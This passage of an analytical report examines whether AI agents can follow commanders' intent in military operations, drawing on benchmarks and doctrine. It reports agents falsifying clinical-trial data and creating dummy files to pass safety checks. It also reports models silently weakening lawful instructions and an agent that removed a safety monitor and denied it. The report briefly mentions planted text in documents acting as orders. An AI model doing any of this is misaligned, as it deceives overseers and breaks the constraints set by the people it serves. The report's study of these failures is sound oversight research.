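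Freestone thinks armies are unlikely to tailor agents to individuals, because they would have to collect and store sensitive data about each one. An enemy who captured a file showing how many soldiers a brigadier usually sacrifices to gain an hour would know roughly how long to keep attacking. Such a file may also be less useful than it seems, since among the company commanders Shattuck studied, those who had worked longer with their superiors did not perform visibly better.

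Some of what an agent needs is not in any file because the commander has not decided it yet. The agent then has to ask, as the Army expects subordinates to do, but in tests so far agents ask too little.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete without information from a person. When the agents received all of that information at the start, they solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks and 64 to 88 percent of the software tasks in at least one of three tries. When they had to decide when to ask for it, the best model solved 38 percent of the database tasks and 12 percent of the software tasks. The agents were able to do the work, and most of the drop came from not recognizing that they needed help. Models in the GPT family tended to start work without noticing that anything was missing. On software tasks, models filled the gaps with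 confident guesses based on common practice.

Agents vary widely in how often they ask questions. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used tasks of this kind to observe three models from late 2025 in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so for the first time, on average, nearly halfway through the task. In a military operation, an agent that waits that long could already have jammed a radio band before asking who was using it.

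In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the harness affected how often agents asked questions more than the model did. Agents asked in about 27 percent of the incomplete runs with one harness and in 9 to 11 percent with the other three. They ask fairly often when the goal is missing but seldom ask about missing constraints. Nobody answered the questions, but the researchers estimated that full answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, and from zero to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing.

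Training can reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only about things that affect the task and that the user can answer. It did as well as GPT-5 on software tasks with incomplete instructions, while asking an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1. At those rates, twenty agents in a brigade, each with one task, would ask 60 questions instead of about 100. Either number is too many for one commander to answer during a battle, but a staff officer who knows the commander could probably answer most of them.

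### Orders that arrive in pieces

The Army's warning that shared understanding is perishable applies to agents when their orders arrive in parts. Commanders usually send a first order, then corrections and additions as the situation changes, and they assume that the reader will combine them all.

Laban and colleagues found that language models perform much worse when an instruction is revealed one piece per turn of a conversation than when they receive it all at once. One task asked how long a boy would need to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour, and the last piece revealed that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before learning this will say three hours, when the right answer is five. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39 percent. All 15 models got worse, including the best of early 2025, and splitting an instruction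 into two pieces was enough to cause the effect.

The models' best runs were only about 16 percent worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They tended to answer too early, make assumptions about the missing facts, and then rely on their earlier answers when those facts arrived. The two models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the rest.

Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. When the instruction came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers then replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the single word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a plain right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes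 and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. A model's own earlier replies often mislead it, but deleting them all also causes new failures. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that giving the model documents to consult does not remove the loss either.

Repeating the instructions helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction, 91 with the instruction split into pieces but given in one list at the start, and 59 with one piece at a time. Restating everything so far at each turn raised the score from 59 to 65, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 77.

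So if division moves the evacuation to another bridge at hour 20, the staff should probably rewrite the whole order and give it to a fresh copy of the fuel agent rather than send the old one a correction. The new copy should also get the current facts about stocks and trucks on the road, but not the old agent's plans. An officer might find this insulting, but with software it takes a few seconds, and it suits agents better than the running conversation people use to keep their understanding up to date.

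### What an agent can see

Moltke and the U.S. Army both favor delegation partly because the officer on the spot usually sees more than headquarters does. A sub-agent may have less information than headquarters. The jamming agent, for example, has a single receiver. It has more current information than headquarters about which bands are busy, but it can't tell who is talking on them, while a clerk in the dispatch office can. This is a good reason to let the agent choose when to transmit and how to follow an enemy who changes frequency, but not to let it decide which bands are safe to block.

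The Army's other reason for delegating, the number of decisions in a battle, still applies when the subordinate sees less. Commanders can let a fast agent with a narrow view make the decisions for which that view is enough, and the staff has to work out which those are.

Software can also give agents a far wider view than any officer has. In the case of the hostage on one of several trucks, Davidovic imagines an agent that searches all the sensor data and notices that three cameras each caught a little blue matching the hostage's clothing. Lacey describes Maven, an American targeting system that combines hundreds of data sources. According to Lacey, Maven made targeting five times faster, adding Anthropic's Claude made it ten times faster again, and the United States was able to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. These figures measure speed and don't show how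 well the system understood the data.

If every agent sees everything, none of them is on the spot in Moltke's sense. The orchestrator knows as much about the diesel as the fuel agent does, so local knowledge is no longer a reason to leave the decision to the fuel agent, and the brigade could just as well centralize it. But a common picture needs radio links, which the enemy attacks. An agent that loses its link has to rely on its own judgment just when it has only its own sensors to go on. A human scout whose radio fails has a similar problem, but can still look around and ask somebody on the road.

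An agent's information also depends on which sources it chooses to consult. The jamming agent, for example, might have had access to the dispatchers' log and never opened it. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses its sources gains a share in the decision, because its choice determines what the commander has to reason from.

Even an agent with every relevant document may fail to draw the conclusion they support. The best military evidence comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who tested models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. They invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. The models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model marked the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail points that planning experts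 had written.

The best of the twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the points right. On average, models made 58 percent of the desirable points that a single document stated outright, 49 percent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 percent of those they had to infer. At least six in ten of the missed points were absent from the brief. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one place and proposed publishing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

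Models scored 66 percent on the higher commander's mission and intent, but 31 percent on the information the commander still needed. The jamming agent's mistake fits this pattern. It could have stated the operation's purpose correctly, but it didn't notice that it needed to know which band the dispatchers used.

These scores do not show that models are worse than a human staff, because the researchers had no human briefs to compare. A planning team needs a week or more to write one. Human planners might also find inference harder than copying. The length limit made the scores understate the models' ability, since GPT-6 Astra scored higher without it. The four experienced planners who marked the same sample of points agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But raising the amount of reasoning from low to high did not close the gap, as it changed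 scores only slightly and not always for the better.

### What is at stake

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (September 2025), Annett and Giordano wrote that a human should approve every engagement because AI systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately or judge the moral weight of consequences. They may be right about these limits, but the two works they cite for them are book chapters from 2020, which provide little evidence about the models of 2025 or 2026.

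Understanding what is at stake can mean knowing which outcomes are worse or caring which one happens. Freestone stresses caring when explaining why people trust each other's word. People can suffer punishment and feel guilt, and machines are outside the relationships of trust that this supports. Caring also affects how people work, since an officer who dreads leaving families behind will recheck the fuel without being asked. But software can check the fuel every minute without dread, provided that it ranks the outcomes correctly.

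The planning test gives some evidence about the ranking. Models made 57 percent of the points the experts had marked as critical and 38 percent of those marked as merely important. This suggests that the models have some sense of what matters most, unless the critical points were just more obvious. The experts also listed specific mistakes to watch for, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Models made the critical mistakes 28 percent of the time and the lesser ones 26 percent, so they were no more careful where an error would do more harm. The marking of mistakes was the least reliable part of the study, so this result needs repeating.

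A more direct test would give an agent the same ambiguous order twice and change only the consequences of a mistake. A mistake would delay the soldiers' mail in one version and strand a bus under fire in the other. An agent that understood the difference would ask more questions when the bus was at risk. *LHAW* already varies how burdensome asking seems to the agent, so the method exists.

A model's maker may judge the stakes differently from the commander. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's planning briefs in mid-sentence, including all five on one crisis, with no refusal message. A brigade would need to find out about such cutoffs before an operation starts.

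How much understanding is enough depends on the job. Lacey expects AI to run the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and expects any country that keeps humans in the loop to lose them. Commander's intent would then be most of what people contribute. The forecast depends on AI that matches people at every cognitive task, which Lacey expects by 2035. Freestone would rule out agents that act on their own in open-ended settings and would forbid agents to communicate with each other, which excludes the orchestrator too. Freestone's best reason, which has little to do with ambiguity, is that a language model takes in orders and data through the same channel, so a sentence that an enemy plants in a document can work as an order. People fall for false orders too, but they don't usually mistake text in a captured document for an order to them.

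The experiments support setting different rules for different tasks more than a general ban. The fuel agent works from stock records that name the owner of each tank. The staff can list the few supplies it must not touch, and a tanker that goes to the wrong place can turn around. The jamming agent picks up voices it cannot identify, nobody has a full list of who else needs the band, and the harm begins as soon as it transmits. A brigade could reasonably let the fuel agent act and then report, but require the jamming agent to ask a person before it blocks any new band within range of the town.

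## Disciplined initiative: when an agent should depart from its orders

Requiring the jamming agent to ask before it blocks a new band works only while somebody can answer. If the radio link fails, the agent must choose between its orders and its own reading of the commander's intent. Officers face the same choice, and armies have a doctrine for it. The proposal's fourth premise is that agents can follow this doctrine, departing from their tasks when, and only when, the intent requires it.

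### The duty to depart from orders

As the U.S. Army describes disciplined initiative, subordinates follow their orders and keep to the plan until they realize that these no longer suit the situation, perhaps because the enemy has done something unexpected or a much better opportunity has come up. They then act on their own judgment to achieve the commander's intent, and report as soon as they can. The Army requires this of them. Australian doctrine also treats initiative as a duty, according to *Meaningful Human Command*.

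Before departing from an order, a subordinate should consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. If there is time, the subordinate tells the commander about the new situation and recommends what to do. A subordinate who is unsure whether to report first or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, as long as the action stays within the intent. The Army still quotes a warning from a 1941 field manual, addressed to everyone from the highest commander to the lowest private, that inaction deserves more severe censure than an error of judgment.

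Commanders must accept risk when subordinates use initiative. They weigh the danger to the force and the mission against the likely benefit, and the Army warns them that waiting for perfect intelligence can increase the risk. The Army distinguishes accepting risk from gambling, which is staking the force without reasonable information about the outcome. Commanders also have to support subordinates who make honest mistakes, and the Army wants those mistakes to happen in training.

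One of the Army's examples of disciplined initiative is the airborne landing in Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever Axis forces they found. The most exaggerated German reports put the number of paratroopers at ten times the true figure. The paratroopers could no longer follow their plan, but they knew their purpose was to shield the landings from the sea, and almost anything they attacked served that purpose. At the bridge, by contrast, civilians share the roads and the airwaves with both armies, so an agent that acts boldly on whatever is nearby is much more likely to hit something the commander wants to protect.

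### Literal obedience and overreach

An agent can get this wrong in two ways. Literal obedience is keeping to the task when the intent calls for a change. Overreach is leaving the task, or breaking a constraint, when the intent does not call for it.

Suppose the fuel agent has orders to send a tanker to the bus depot every six hours and to leave the hospital's diesel tank alone. At hour 22 a shell hits the depot, and the drivers move their buses to a schoolyard. An agent that keeps sending the tanker to the empty depot is following its orders too literally. At hour 40 the buses run out of diesel with three hundred people still waiting. An agent that drains the hospital's tank to fuel the last few trips has overreached, because the hospital's generator is keeping patients on ventilators alive.

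Overreach is an old problem in mission command. In early August 1870, Moltke planned to hold the French army on the river Saar with his Second Army while the First and Third Armies closed in on its flanks. Karl von Steinmetz, who commanded the First Army, moved it south across the roads that the Second Army needed. On August 6 one of his division commanders, Georg von Kameke, saw what he took for a French rearguard on the heights at Spicheren. When he asked for orders, his corps commander told him to use his own judgment, and he attacked. A whole French corps held the heights. Neighboring Prussian units marched toward the gunfire without waiting for orders, and the French withdrew that evening. But the Prussians had lost nearly 5,000 men, and Moltke could no longer fight the battle he had planned on the Saar.

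Moltke was forgiving about Spicheren in his history of the war, writing that nobody had foreseen the battle but that a tactical victory nearly always fits into a strategic plan. Twelve days after Spicheren, at Gravelotte, Steinmetz again attacked before Moltke wanted him to, this time across a ravine and with terrible losses. In September the king reassigned him as a governor.

Kameke and Steinmetz made different kinds of mistakes. Kameke was wrong about the facts, and if he had been right about the rearguard, taking the heights would have been a reasonable use of initiative. Steinmetz knew which roads to keep clear because Moltke had told him, but he put his own idea of how to beat the French ahead of his superior's. A better view of the battlefield might have stopped Kameke, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Steinmetz.

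A subordinate who thinks about departing from an order is placing a bet. Let p be the probability that the departure serves the intent, G the gain if it does, and H the harm if it doesn't. On average, departing is the better choice when

pG > (1 − p)H

or, rearranged, when

p > H / (G + H)

Sending the tanker to the schoolyard could keep the buses running for hours if they have moved there, and would waste a short drive if they haven't. If the gain is ten times the harm, the agent should send it when the chance that the buses have moved is better than 1 in 11. For the hospital's tank, the harm might be twenty times the gain, so the agent would need to be more than 95 percent sure that the generator no longer needed the diesel. The Army's advice to act when in doubt is therefore good for the tanker decision but would be dangerous to follow at the hospital.

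But the formula relies on the agent's own estimate of p, which pressure for a result can distort. Kameke was eager to advance when he mistook a corps for a rearguard.

### How knowing the goal can lead to overreach

A fuel agent that knows only its delivery schedule has no reason to take fuel from the hospital's tank. The commander's paragraph gives it a reason, because it says that by the end everyone who wants to leave should be across the river. That sentence would lead a sensible agent to redirect the tanker, but it could also lead a less sensible one to drain the hospital's tank, and at hour 40 only the rule about the tank prevents this.

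Planning software that treats rules as constraints never breaks one, however much it would gain. A program can instead subtract a penalty for each broken rule and look for the plan with the highest value of

V(x) − λn(x)

where V(x) is the value of plan x, n(x) is the number of rules it breaks and λ is the penalty. It will then break a rule whenever the gain is greater than λ. A language-model agent works in neither way. It reads the goal and the rule as sentences in the same text, and how firmly it keeps to the rule depends on its training and on everything else in the text.

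So telling an agent the purpose of its orders could make it both less likely to follow them too literally and more likely to overreach. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

### Agents under pressure for results

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put agents in 40 situations where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. They later ran the benchmark on models from 2026. Each agent received a role with explicit rules, a task of several steps, and files and programs to work with. In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people. The database holds 55 patients, but 25 have a laboratory value just over the eligibility limit. MiniMax-M2.7 decided that those 25 values might be data entry errors,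 although nothing suggested this, and overwrote them with lower ones.

Every scenario came in two versions. One ordered the agent to achieve the result, while the other only made clear how much depended on it. Four language models judged what each agent had done, and the researchers counted a run as a violation if the typical judgment was that the agent had broken the rules on purpose. The rates for six of the twelve models were:

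| Model | Result only encouraged (%) | Result ordered (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5 | 45.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4 | 69.2 | 62.8 |

Nine of the twelve models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Where a model completed both versions of a scenario, it broke the rules 34 percent of the time when ordered to achieve the result and 29 percent when only encouraged to. This small difference is a problem for commanding by intent, because a commander can't expect to prevent violations by describing a result instead of demanding it. But Li and colleagues included a target in both versions and never tested the task alone, so they can't say how many of the violations the target caused.

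When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, the models identified 247 of their 298 violations as unethical. A brigade therefore learns little about how an agent will behave under pressure by asking it whether it may drain a hospital's fuel tank. Behavior also depended on the setting. Agents manipulated experimental data in 67 percent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in less than 5 percent when doing nearly the same job for a grant renewal. An agent that follows the rules when managing supplies might therefore break them when coordinating an evacuation.

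Claude Opus 4.7's clean record shows that an agent can have a demanding target and still keep its rules, although with only 40 scenarios its true failure rate could be almost 9 percent. Newer models aren't reliably better. Of the nine model families that Li and colleagues compared across generations, five improved and four got worse. GPT's failure rate rose from 6 percent to 21 percent between versions 5.1 and 5.5. The benchmark also has no scenario in which breaking a rule was right, so an agent could get a perfect score by obeying its rules literally.

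### Agents that quietly change the order

Agents can also overreach by being too cautious. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as writing an HR policy or drafting already negotiated payment terms. Models could follow the instructions or suggest changes separately, and AlShikh counted how often they instead weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 43 percent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30 percent. The other 13 models, all from other families, averaged 6 percent, and the highest rate among them was Gemini 4 Neon's 14 percent.

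A Claude model had the best record in one test, and two later Claude models had the worst in the other. A brigade therefore can't choose an agent based on a single score for good behavior. An agent with Opus 5.5's habits might leave the hospital's tank alone but also decide, without telling anyone, that the jamming schedule was too aggressive. The models were different versions doing different work, so these results don't prove that training a model to respect rules makes it meddle with orders.

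The worst part is that Claude did not report these changes. An officer who departs from orders has to report it, so that the commander can adjust everyone else's work. When AlShikh challenged Claude over 65 of the changes, it admitted substituting its own judgment in three quarters of them, but a commander has to suspect a change before asking about it.

### Meeting the target and missing the point

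Some of the violations that Li and colleagues found were literal obedience as well as overreach. The recruitment agent produced its 50 invitations, but the trial would have been worthless. In other scenarios, a program checked only that a safety log existed, and some agents created dummy files to pass such checks. Telling an agent the purpose of its orders doesn't help if it treats the purpose as another target to hit. In the bridge example, if thirty people are still waiting at hour 48, an agent could record them as having declined to leave. By its records, everyone who "wants to leave" would then be across the river.

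Neither experiment covers the simpler case of the tanker and the empty depot, where the agent has nothing to gain and carries on with its orders. The sub-agent that looked up a song when the user wanted a novel made this kind of error, though it never received the user's purpose. Human subordinates make it too. Some of Shattuck's company commanders stuck to their assigned mission after the larger aim was in danger.

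Shattuck's method could measure both excessive literal obedience and overreach in agents. Researchers would give each agent an order and then change the situation, making the task pointless in half the cases and only harder in the other half. An agent that never departs from its orders would fail every case where the task had become pointless, and one that departs too readily would fail many where it had only become harder. Running the same cases with and without the commander's intent would show whether including it prevents more errors of literal obedience than it causes errors of overreach.

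### What developers train models to do

The companies that build the models face the same two errors in civilian work. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, sums this up as understanding what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. The arrangement resembles a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

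In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, but that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to raise the matter instead. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user might regret it, but must not treat its prediction that the user will change their mind as the user's decision.

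Two other provisions would be useful to a brigade. A model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step, which matters when an orchestrator could ask another agent to drain the tank. It should also treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation. Under a practical rule in the previous version (OpenAI, 2025), a model deciding when to ask should consider which actions depend most on assumptions about what the user intends. By that rule, the fuel agent can choose the tanker's route but should ask before draining the tank.

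OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully live up to its specification. Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in hard cases, which are the ones that matter for initiative.

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to train its Claude models. It asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and relies more on character and judgment than OpenAI's document does. Anthropic also issues narrower guidelines on particular subjects, but wants Claude to recognize the deeper intention behind them, that it behave safely and ethically, much as a commander's intent stands behind detailed orders. According to a passage Mowshowitz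 quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should be open about declining part of a task, acting as a "transparent conscientious objector". By that standard, the silent changes that AlShikh found are failures of training, regardless of whether the changes themselves were justified.

### An officer's duty

Neither company trains its models to do quite what armies ask of officers. When officers are in doubt and out of time, the Army wants them to act, whereas OpenAI wants its models to check with a person or find a safer alternative. OpenAI also describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. The cautious approach is clearly better for most office work and for the hospital's tank. But mission command is most valuable when the commander is out of reach, and an agent that waits for an answer then gains nothing from knowing the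 commander's intent.

The law also limits an officer's obedience. American soldiers must obey lawful orders and may presume that a superior's order is lawful. That presumption does not cover an order to commit an obvious crime, and obedience is no defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley told a court-martial that he had been following orders when his platoon killed villagers at My Lai in 1968, but the court-martial convicted him of murder. A brigade commander who orders an officer to hide ammunition trucks among the evacuation buses should expect the officer to refuse.

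An agent might refuse too, but for a different reason and perhaps in different cases. Its limits come from the company that trained it, and the company can change them with the next version of the model. The brigade commander's agent therefore also answers to the company, which doesn't know about the bridge and whose rules take precedence over the commander's orders. Some of those rules will match the law of war, but others may stop the agent from taking lawful and necessary actions. If the brigade removes refusals as Nichols does, it may also remove the refusal about the ammunition trucks.

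Officers can go to prison for obeying a criminal order or refusing a lawful one, so they have a strong personal reason to work out whether an order is lawful. An agent has no such reason, so an armed force has to test which orders the agent will refuse, and test again whenever the model changes.

### Giving the reason with the rule

If agents break rules because they know what the goal is for and not what the rule is for, the obvious repair is to explain both. The order about the hospital could read:

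> Leave the hospital's tank alone. It runs the generator, and there are patients on ventilators. If you think this no longer applies, ask the logistics officer. Do not decide it yourself, even if the buses stop.

The explanation lets an agent apply the rule to cases its wording doesn't cover. An agent that knows about the ventilators can infer that it should also leave alone the tanker on its way to refill that tank. It can also see that the ban might end once the patients have left, and ask whether it has.

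But an agent can also use the reason for an order as an excuse to break it. If an agent is told that the diesel is for patients on ventilators, one unconfirmed report that the patients have gone gives it an argument for taking the diesel. The recruitment agent in Li and colleagues' test did something like this. Its instructions said that it must recruit only patients who genuinely met the medical criteria, which left little doubt about what the rule was for, but it changed the facts about patients until they fit the criteria. Explaining a rule more fully is unlikely to stop an agent that reasons in this way.

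Nobody has yet shown how much it helps to give an agent the reasons for its rules. Li and colleagues stated the rules in every scenario but did not compare versions with and without an explanation of them. OpenAI is exploring ways to train models on its values as well as on the rules that follow from them, and has promised results later. The best related evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' work on hand-offs, in which plainly stating that work had to stop did more than any other detail to prevent forbidden actions.

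The last two sentences of the hospital order are probably more important than the explanation. They let the agent consider whether the rule still makes sense but not act on its conclusion. Locking the valve so that only a person can open it would be safer still.

That has a drawback, which the commander should accept knowingly. Suppose the last patient leaves the hospital at hour 38, the radio link fails at hour 39, and the buses run out of fuel at hour 40. A fuel officer would walk to the hospital, find the wards empty and take the diesel. The agent obeys its order and leaves the diesel in the tank, so three hundred people remain on the wrong side of the river.

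## Competence, trust and back-briefs: how a commander could know that an agent has understood

To knowingly accept a risk like the one at the hospital, a commander needs a fair idea of what the agent will do when the radio link fails. The fifth premise is that the commander can get this idea before the operation starts. Commanders learn what to expect from officers mostly by working with them for months. But a brigade may have had its agents for only a week, and the supplier may have changed the model inside them the day before the operation.

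### What an agent can offer in place of acquaintance

The U.S. Army holds that trust usually takes time to build. Commanders continually assess their subordinates' competence and delegate more to those whose judgment they trust. They also look for character and commitment, but in the Army's view, soldiers must see someone act on their values before those values become a reason for trust. Much of this trust develops while people train together and share hardship and danger. Subordinates must also trust their commander, because they are more willing to use their initiative when they believe the commander will stand by the result.

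Competence is the easiest of these for an agent to demonstrate, because a staff can test software far more often than it could test an officer. Shared experience also gives a commander evidence of how a subordinate works in bad conditions, and an agent's logs can provide part of that evidence. They may be more detailed than a commander's memory of an officer's work. But the logs are evidence only about the model that took part, so if the supplier replaces that model, the brigade in effect has a new subordinate, even if the agent keeps its name. The agent is also in no danger itself, so steady performance under shellfire isn't evidence of its commitment.

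An agent's character is harder to judge than its competence. A commander who sees an officer refuse to falsify a fuel return will probably trust that officer's casualty reports too. But an agent's good conduct in one job is weaker evidence of how it will behave in the next, as the contrast between the journal article and the grant renewal in Li and colleagues' tests suggests.

An agent doesn't need upward trust as an officer does. It has no career to protect, and a commander can instruct it to take more or less initiative. But upward trust also makes people candid. A captain who trusts the colonel is more likely to admit losing a tanker, whereas an agent's candor depends on its training. AlShikh found models that changed their instructions without reporting the change.

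In large battles, Army units move between headquarters so often that commanders have no time to get to know a new team and must assume from its schooling that it has a basic level of competence. A new agent has no comparable record, so the brigade has to establish its competence in some other way.

### Two agents and two levels of control

The Army tells commanders to allow as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk permits, and lists factors to consider. It wrote the list for units of soldiers, but most of it applies to software without much strain. A staff at the bridge might fill it in like this:

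| Factor | Fuel agent | Jamming agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Shells a depot now and then | Changes frequency to escape the jamming |
| Coordination needed | Little, because most deliveries can be an hour late | Close, because the brigade and the buses share the airwaves |
| Risk | Usually a wasted trip | Stopped buses, within seconds |
| Legal and ethical ambiguity | Mostly limited to civilian stocks, which the staff can list | Present in almost every transmission near the town |
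| Training | Can rehearse on past supply records | Has little realistic practice, since peacetime jamming would disrupt civilian radio |
| Trust | The staff can compare each delivery with the plan | The staff may never learn whom it silenced |
| Shared understanding | Has records of most of what it needs to know | Cannot tell who is talking |

Six of the seven rows favor giving the fuel agent more freedom. The first favors the jamming agent, because an enemy operator can change frequency faster than an officer can approve a new order. The Army gives the factors no weights and treats the choice as part of the art of command. The commander can avoid some of the conflict by letting the jamming agent follow the enemy's frequency changes freely within a list of bands that a person has cleared.

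The Army also expects commanders to tighten and loosen control between phases. By hour 40, when diesel is short, every delivery to the trucks may leave some passengers without a ride, so the fuel agent needs closer direction than at hour 10, even if it has made no mistakes. Once the last bus has crossed, the dispatchers no longer need their radio band, so the commander can give the jamming agent more freedom to act.

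The last three rows depend on evidence about the agents themselves, and a brigade that has none should fill them in pessimistically.

### Qualifying an agent

Nichols would qualify agents by the tasks they have carried out. He uses results from Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Nichols reports that this "time horizon" was four minutes in 2023 and now exceeds 16 hours, the most the nonprofit can reliably measure. He finds the figure useful for tracking progress but not for judging a subordinate, and prefers the results for individual tasks, which are uneven. Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six tries, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

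An officer's qualifications usually build on one another, so a commander can assume that someone who plans a division's fuel for a week can also read a fuel gauge. The commander has to test an agent on both. Two failures on one short task are weak evidence, and the cause may have been trivial, but a trivial cause can still send a tanker to the wrong town.

Nichols would feed such results into the military's existing assessments of whether units can perform their essential tasks. The brigade would then have a list of the fuel agent's proven skills, such as reading stock records, planning routes and rationing diesel. The agent that took the buses' diesel might have passed every item on that list, but it lacked the ability to notice that a correctly performed task had stopped serving its purpose. Nichols comes closer to testing this ability when he suggests that commanders build trust by observing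 how agents perform while cut off from command.

Richard and colleagues examine what test results can show about an agent in the field. They divide the case for fielding a system into claims, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. They identified eight assumptions that testers make about the system under test, drawing on 240 documented testing practices. For example, testers assume that the system's objective stays fixed and that results remain valid until somebody declares a change. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. An agent that keeps notes may behave differently next week even though nobody has changed its software, so nothing prompts a retest.

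In one of the paper's scenarios, a system reorders priorities between levels of command. It may have received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output looks the same either way. Similarly, the agent may turn a tanker off at the bridge toward the schoolyard because it read a report that the buses had moved, or because it misread a map. If the staff checks only where the tanker went, it will count both decisions as successes. Shattuck discounted three of his officers' correct answers for this reason. To tell the cases apart, the staff needs a record of what the agent had read before it sent the tanker.

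Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about a whole system, but that testers could support narrower ones as the methods mature. "The fuel agent understands the commander's intent" is a broad claim. A narrower one might read:

> During this 48-hour operation, with the four depots on the attached list and no notes from earlier operations, the fuel agent does not draw on a reserved tank. It never tried to in 300 rehearsals, and the valves are locked. This claim lapses if anyone changes the model, the tools or the orders. The brigade logistics officer is responsible for renewing it.

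The last two sentences follow the paper's advice to give evidence an expiry condition and an owner, so that the commander keeps renewing the decision to field an agent. The paper also suggests keeping a frozen copy of the system that passed the tests and replaying samples of live data to it. If the frozen fuel agent would send a tanker north and the one that has been working for 20 hours sends it south, somebody should find out why, though the reason may only be that the working agent knows more.

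The paper's analysis is based on public documents and a dozen interviews. It includes no experiment that shows how badly the established methods fail on agents, and classified programs may already have fixed some of the problems.

### Right once and right every time

A qualification based on one success can mislead even when the task is easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Given several tries, they found a right answer in every family. But they averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

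The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a brigade should worry more about a drone that counts buses than about an agent that reads stock records. The exam also tests models without tools, so it doesn't measure how reliably an agent finishes a job.

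Over a long operation, though, even a small error rate makes an error likely. Suppose the fuel agent makes one easy decision every two hours, or 24 in all, and gets each right 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it makes no mistake in the whole operation with probability

0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48

The agent's errors may instead cluster in one kind of decision, as the models' errors clustered in visual questions. If its average accuracy were the same, this would not make an error-free run more likely, but the staff could look for the kind of decision it most often gets wrong.

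Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate reliability from the success rate altogether. They measure whether an agent behaves alike in identical conditions, whether it copes with faults and rewording, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. For the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, take the share of successes p, and compute

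(2p − 1)²

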